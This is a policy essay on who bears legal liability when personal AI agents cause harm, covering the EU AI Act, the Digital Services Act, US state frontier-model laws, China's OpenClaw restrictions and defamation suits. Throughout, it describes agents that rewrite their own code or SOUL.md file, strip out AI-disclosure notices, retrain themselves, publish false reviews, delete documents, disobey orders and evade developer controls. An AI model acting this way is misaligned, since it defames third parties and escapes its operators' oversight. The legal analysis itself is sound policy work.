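The AI Act's most relevant rule for personal agents is about disclosure, and it applies to open-source systems too. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting. If its provider can't predict when the agent will interact with people, the agent should disclose this whenever an interaction is reasonably likely. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) says this may go further than providers expected.

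With a rule like this, Scott Shambaugh could have learned the name of MJ Rathbun's operator. The rule might also help the builder, but a single review may not count as an interaction, which the Commission describes as a two-way exchange.

The rule is harder to apply to an agent like the one in Dublin. The duty falls on the system's provider. Under the Act, placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, and the developers of a free program could argue that they have none. The Commission also exempts open-source components that are not complete AI systems, such as a model or a tool. If the man combined exempt components into a working agent, he might be the provider himself, because the Act also covers people who put a system into service for their own use. However, the Commission's examples of providers are organisations, and lawmakers probably did not mean to include a person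 using an agent to find a kitchen builder.

The Commission wants disclosure built into the agent's architecture, but some agents can rewrite their own code and could remove the disclosure notice. A provider has to ensure disclosure throughout the life of the system "as placed on the market", which leaves it unclear who is responsible after an agent has removed the notice.

### The exclusion for personal use

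The man is most able to control the agent, but the AI Act gives him no duties as its user. The Act calls users of AI systems deployers, but excludes people who use them for a purely personal, non-professional activity. The amended text keeps this exclusion. According to the Commission, the exclusion covers even a person who makes deepfakes and shares them on social media in a personal capacity.

The exclusion would not apply if he regularly earned money from the activity. If he were a rival builder who used the agent to win work, he would be a deployer and might have to label some of what it published. The exclusion does not exempt him from other laws.

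### Download sites and review sites

When a developer uploads a model to a public site, the Commission treats the developer, not the site, as the provider. The review site is not a deployer either, because it only distributes what the agent wrote. The Commission encourages such sites to keep AI labels and help people recognise AI-generated content, but the AI Act doesn't oblige them to.

The builder's quickest remedy is probably under a different law, the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, a website is generally not liable for illegal content its users post until it knows about it, but then it must act quickly to keep that protection. She can therefore report the review to the website without knowing who runs the agent. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects websites from defamation claims over their users' posts, even after a complaint.

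### American laws on large developers

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, from November 2026, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which the law firm Morrison Foerster published in July:

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
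| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times as many as the man's model. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law focuses on catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A false review does far less harm than that, and the builder can't sue under this law.

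Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

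A liability rule like the SAFE AI Act's would be easiest to apply if the agent had edited only SOUL.md. The model would still be the one its developer released, and the developer would not have intended the false review. After the overnight retraining, the developer could argue that the harmful model was no longer its own. Blaming the developer would be even harder if the man had deliberately trained the model to write false reviews.

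The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has published two model bills for US states. The first treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party has "substantially altered" it. The institute's one-page summary adds that the change must be unforeseeable. People routinely retrain open models, so the developer would often remain liable under the summary's wording but might escape liability under the bill's. The second bill would let victims claim without proving negligence or a defect, but only for catastrophic harm.

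Some proposals also treat home users differently than the EU does. An AI liability bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer to include someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government could stop a company from releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, or stop people from using it. The risk would have to be imminent and involve over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such risks could include a model evading its developer's controls. For models with open weights, an order would work much better before release than after.

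### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China has responded to OpenClaw more directly. In March 2026, notices warned government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing it on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used their company's network. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines and that the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance.

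China's cyber emergency team also wrote a usage guide for OpenClaw after "lobster victims" reported that their agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. The guide's intended readers include ordinary users, and it is one of the few official documents written for people who run personal agents.

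An employer can enforce a ban across its own computers and network, but a guide for home users is only advice, so someone in China in the same position as the man in Dublin could ignore it.

### Suing the operator

The builder could sue the man for defamation. In Ireland, someone who publishes a defamatory statement can be liable even if they weren't careless. In the United States, a private person usually has to prove that the publisher was at least negligent. The man might argue that he neither wrote the review nor knew about it. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice. But the airline had put the chatbot on its own website to answer customers, so the case is only a rough guide for agents that people run at home.

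To prove negligence, she would have to show that the man owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her loss. It is unclear what reasonable care means for someone whose agent edits itself. A court might expect him to lock SOUL.md or to approve each post, but few people would know how to check a retrained model. Courts in Ireland and many other countries are also reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases.

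If the agent had broken into the builder's email account instead, the police might investigate. Computer misuse offences usually require that a person acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to prove against someone who was asleep at the time. Prosecutors can't charge the agent because it isn't a legal person. The man would have a much weaker defence if he learned of the break-in and left the agent running, as MJ Rathbun's operator did after the attack on Shambaugh.

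But the builder has to find him first. A court can order the review site to disclose its records on the account, but she would have to pay lawyers to get the order, and the account details may be false.

Then she may have to prove what the agent changed. The evidence is on the man's computer, where he or the agent could have overwritten it. Who deleted the line from SOUL.md may not matter to a claim against him, because he chose to run the agent either way, but it could matter a lot to a claim against the model's developer, who would blame the retraining. An operator who keeps careful logs could also create evidence against himself, so the law may reward people who keep none. Courts could reduce this problem by presuming, when an operator let an agent edit itself without any record, that the missing record would have hurt his case.

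### Suing a developer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against companies that supply software. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. The court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence.

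The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not cover OpenClaw. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but not a damaged reputation. Someone whose family photos an agent deleted might have a claim against a company that sold the agent, but the builder would not.

Defamation claims against developers have not fared much better under American law. In 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a radio host's case against OpenAI over false claims by ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the host had not shown that the company was negligent. A stranger reading an agent's review sees no such warning, so a court could decide differently in such a case.

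### Who should have the duty?

Developers are the easiest group to regulate because there are few of them and they can test a model before releasing it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of their capabilities, whatever their intended use. The main objection is that developers can't control what others do with open weights. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* attacks the RAISE Act on these grounds, comparing it to holding Ford responsible when criminals misuse its cars. The comparison is fair for deliberate misuse, but carmakers are still responsible for faulty brakes. Making developers fully liable for every altered copy could also end open releases.

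Under the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a provider's safeguards should take account of foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). As a compromise, a similar rule for agents could make developers responsible when a simple prompt defeats a safeguard, but not when someone retrains the model. Retraining is now easy enough that courts would have to decide which modifications are significant.

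Operators have the most control, so they are the natural people to hold responsible. But they are often hard to find, may be unable to pay, and may not understand what their agents have changed. Inspecting home computers to enforce detailed rules would also seriously invade privacy. It seems more practical to give operators a narrower duty to stop an agent and keep its files once they learn it has harmed someone. This could prevent later harms, though not the first.

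Download sites could refuse to host models with known dangers, or check who downloads them. The Commission already accepts reasonable identity checks as compatible with an open-source licence, and the Future of Life Institute's first bill would let courts hold distributors jointly liable with developers. But sites can't tell how people will use a model, and anyone who wanted to avoid the checks could get a copy elsewhere.

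Agents often reach the people they harm through online services. A review site can remove a post or suspend an account without knowing which model wrote the post or whether the agent had changed itself. But the site may not know that a reviewer is an agent, and requiring everyone to prove their identity would expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. If a site were liable for every false review, it might delete honest criticism of bad builders to avoid the risk.
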